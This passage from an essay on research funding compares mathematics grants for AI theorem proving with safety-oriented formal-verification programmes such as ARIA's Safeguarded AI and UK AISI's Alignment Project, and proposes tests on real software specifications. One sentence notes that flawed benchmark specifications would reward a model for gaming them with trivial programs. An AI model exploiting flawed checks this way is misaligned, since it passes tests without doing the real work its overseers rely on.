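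Naming safety as a goal also changes who applies and what they have to show. A panel choosing projects for mathematics asks whether mathematicians will benefit. In 2026, Ammann's programme at ARIA opened a call by asking which are "the most ambitious, security-critical systems we can verify today". Applicants have to name a system, and reviewers can ask what would happen if it failed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets a similarly concrete goal, that AI-produced code, chip designs and control systems should come with quantitative guarantees of correctness and of failing safely.

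The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a larger programme of this kind, the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and UK AISI put total support at £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. The partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is also the Lean FRO's largest donor. In August 2025 the institute invited Lean users to apply, including people who had never worked on safety. Recruiting Lean users is a cheap way to act on Dougherty's warning, since it applies existing skills to a new problem without paying for new tools.

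Grants labelled as safety work can still advance capabilities, however. AI companies can train on FV-Spec as easily as on Mathbench, and their models would get better at proving software correct. That would help defence more than higher olympiad scores would. But the skill also has offensive uses, since attackers could exploit bugs like those Claude found in the open-source libraries. Defenders have an advantage because they can fix a bug once and prove it is gone, while an attacker needs a new one each time.

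Grants for pure mathematics arguably serve the same end. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* points to AI's success with Erdős problems and with proofs that won Fields Medals. It argues that if AI can write the proofs, verification can spread to far more software, and security would depend less on racing to patch each new flaw. This is probably right about proofs, and mathematics donors can fairly claim a little of the credit. But the problem of specifications would remain, as Dodds of Galois discusses in *Specifications Don't Exist*.

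For the same reason, the quality of a safety benchmark matters more than its label. Bursuc and colleagues found problems in about a quarter of the specifications they sampled, and a model trained on such a collection would be rewarded for programs like the empty-list one. A donor could pay people to review the specifications and add test theorems before release. Companies have less reason to do this dull work for others' benefit.

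Grants with a safety purpose can also fail. Dougherty mentions that Forall R&D received money to test whether AI could make fuzz-testing tools rapidly improve themselves while running, and the result was negative. Publishing this result would still help other donors, but Dougherty admits he has not yet written it up.

Focused research organizations like the Lean FRO run for about five years, which may be too far ahead to plan while AI is changing so fast. In *AI security via formal methods*, Quinn Dougherty proposes "microFROs", sprints of roughly 90 to 200 days that would assemble a team, finish one job and disband. These would suit a task such as verifying one component of SSH, but they would suit Mathlib badly, because a shared library needs people who will still be there when the next version of Lean breaks something. AI for Math grants last one to two years, an awkward middle length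 for projects that general models may soon overtake.

A mathematics fund could adopt part of the safety approach without changing its purpose by asking every team that builds a translation or proof tool to try it on one real software specification and publish the result, including failures. The team working on document-level autoformalization might try its tool on a published encryption standard, and the Isabelle team might use a module of seL4. Each test would take a small share of a $620,000 grant and give the fund evidence about whether its tools are useful for security, which grant titles can't provide.
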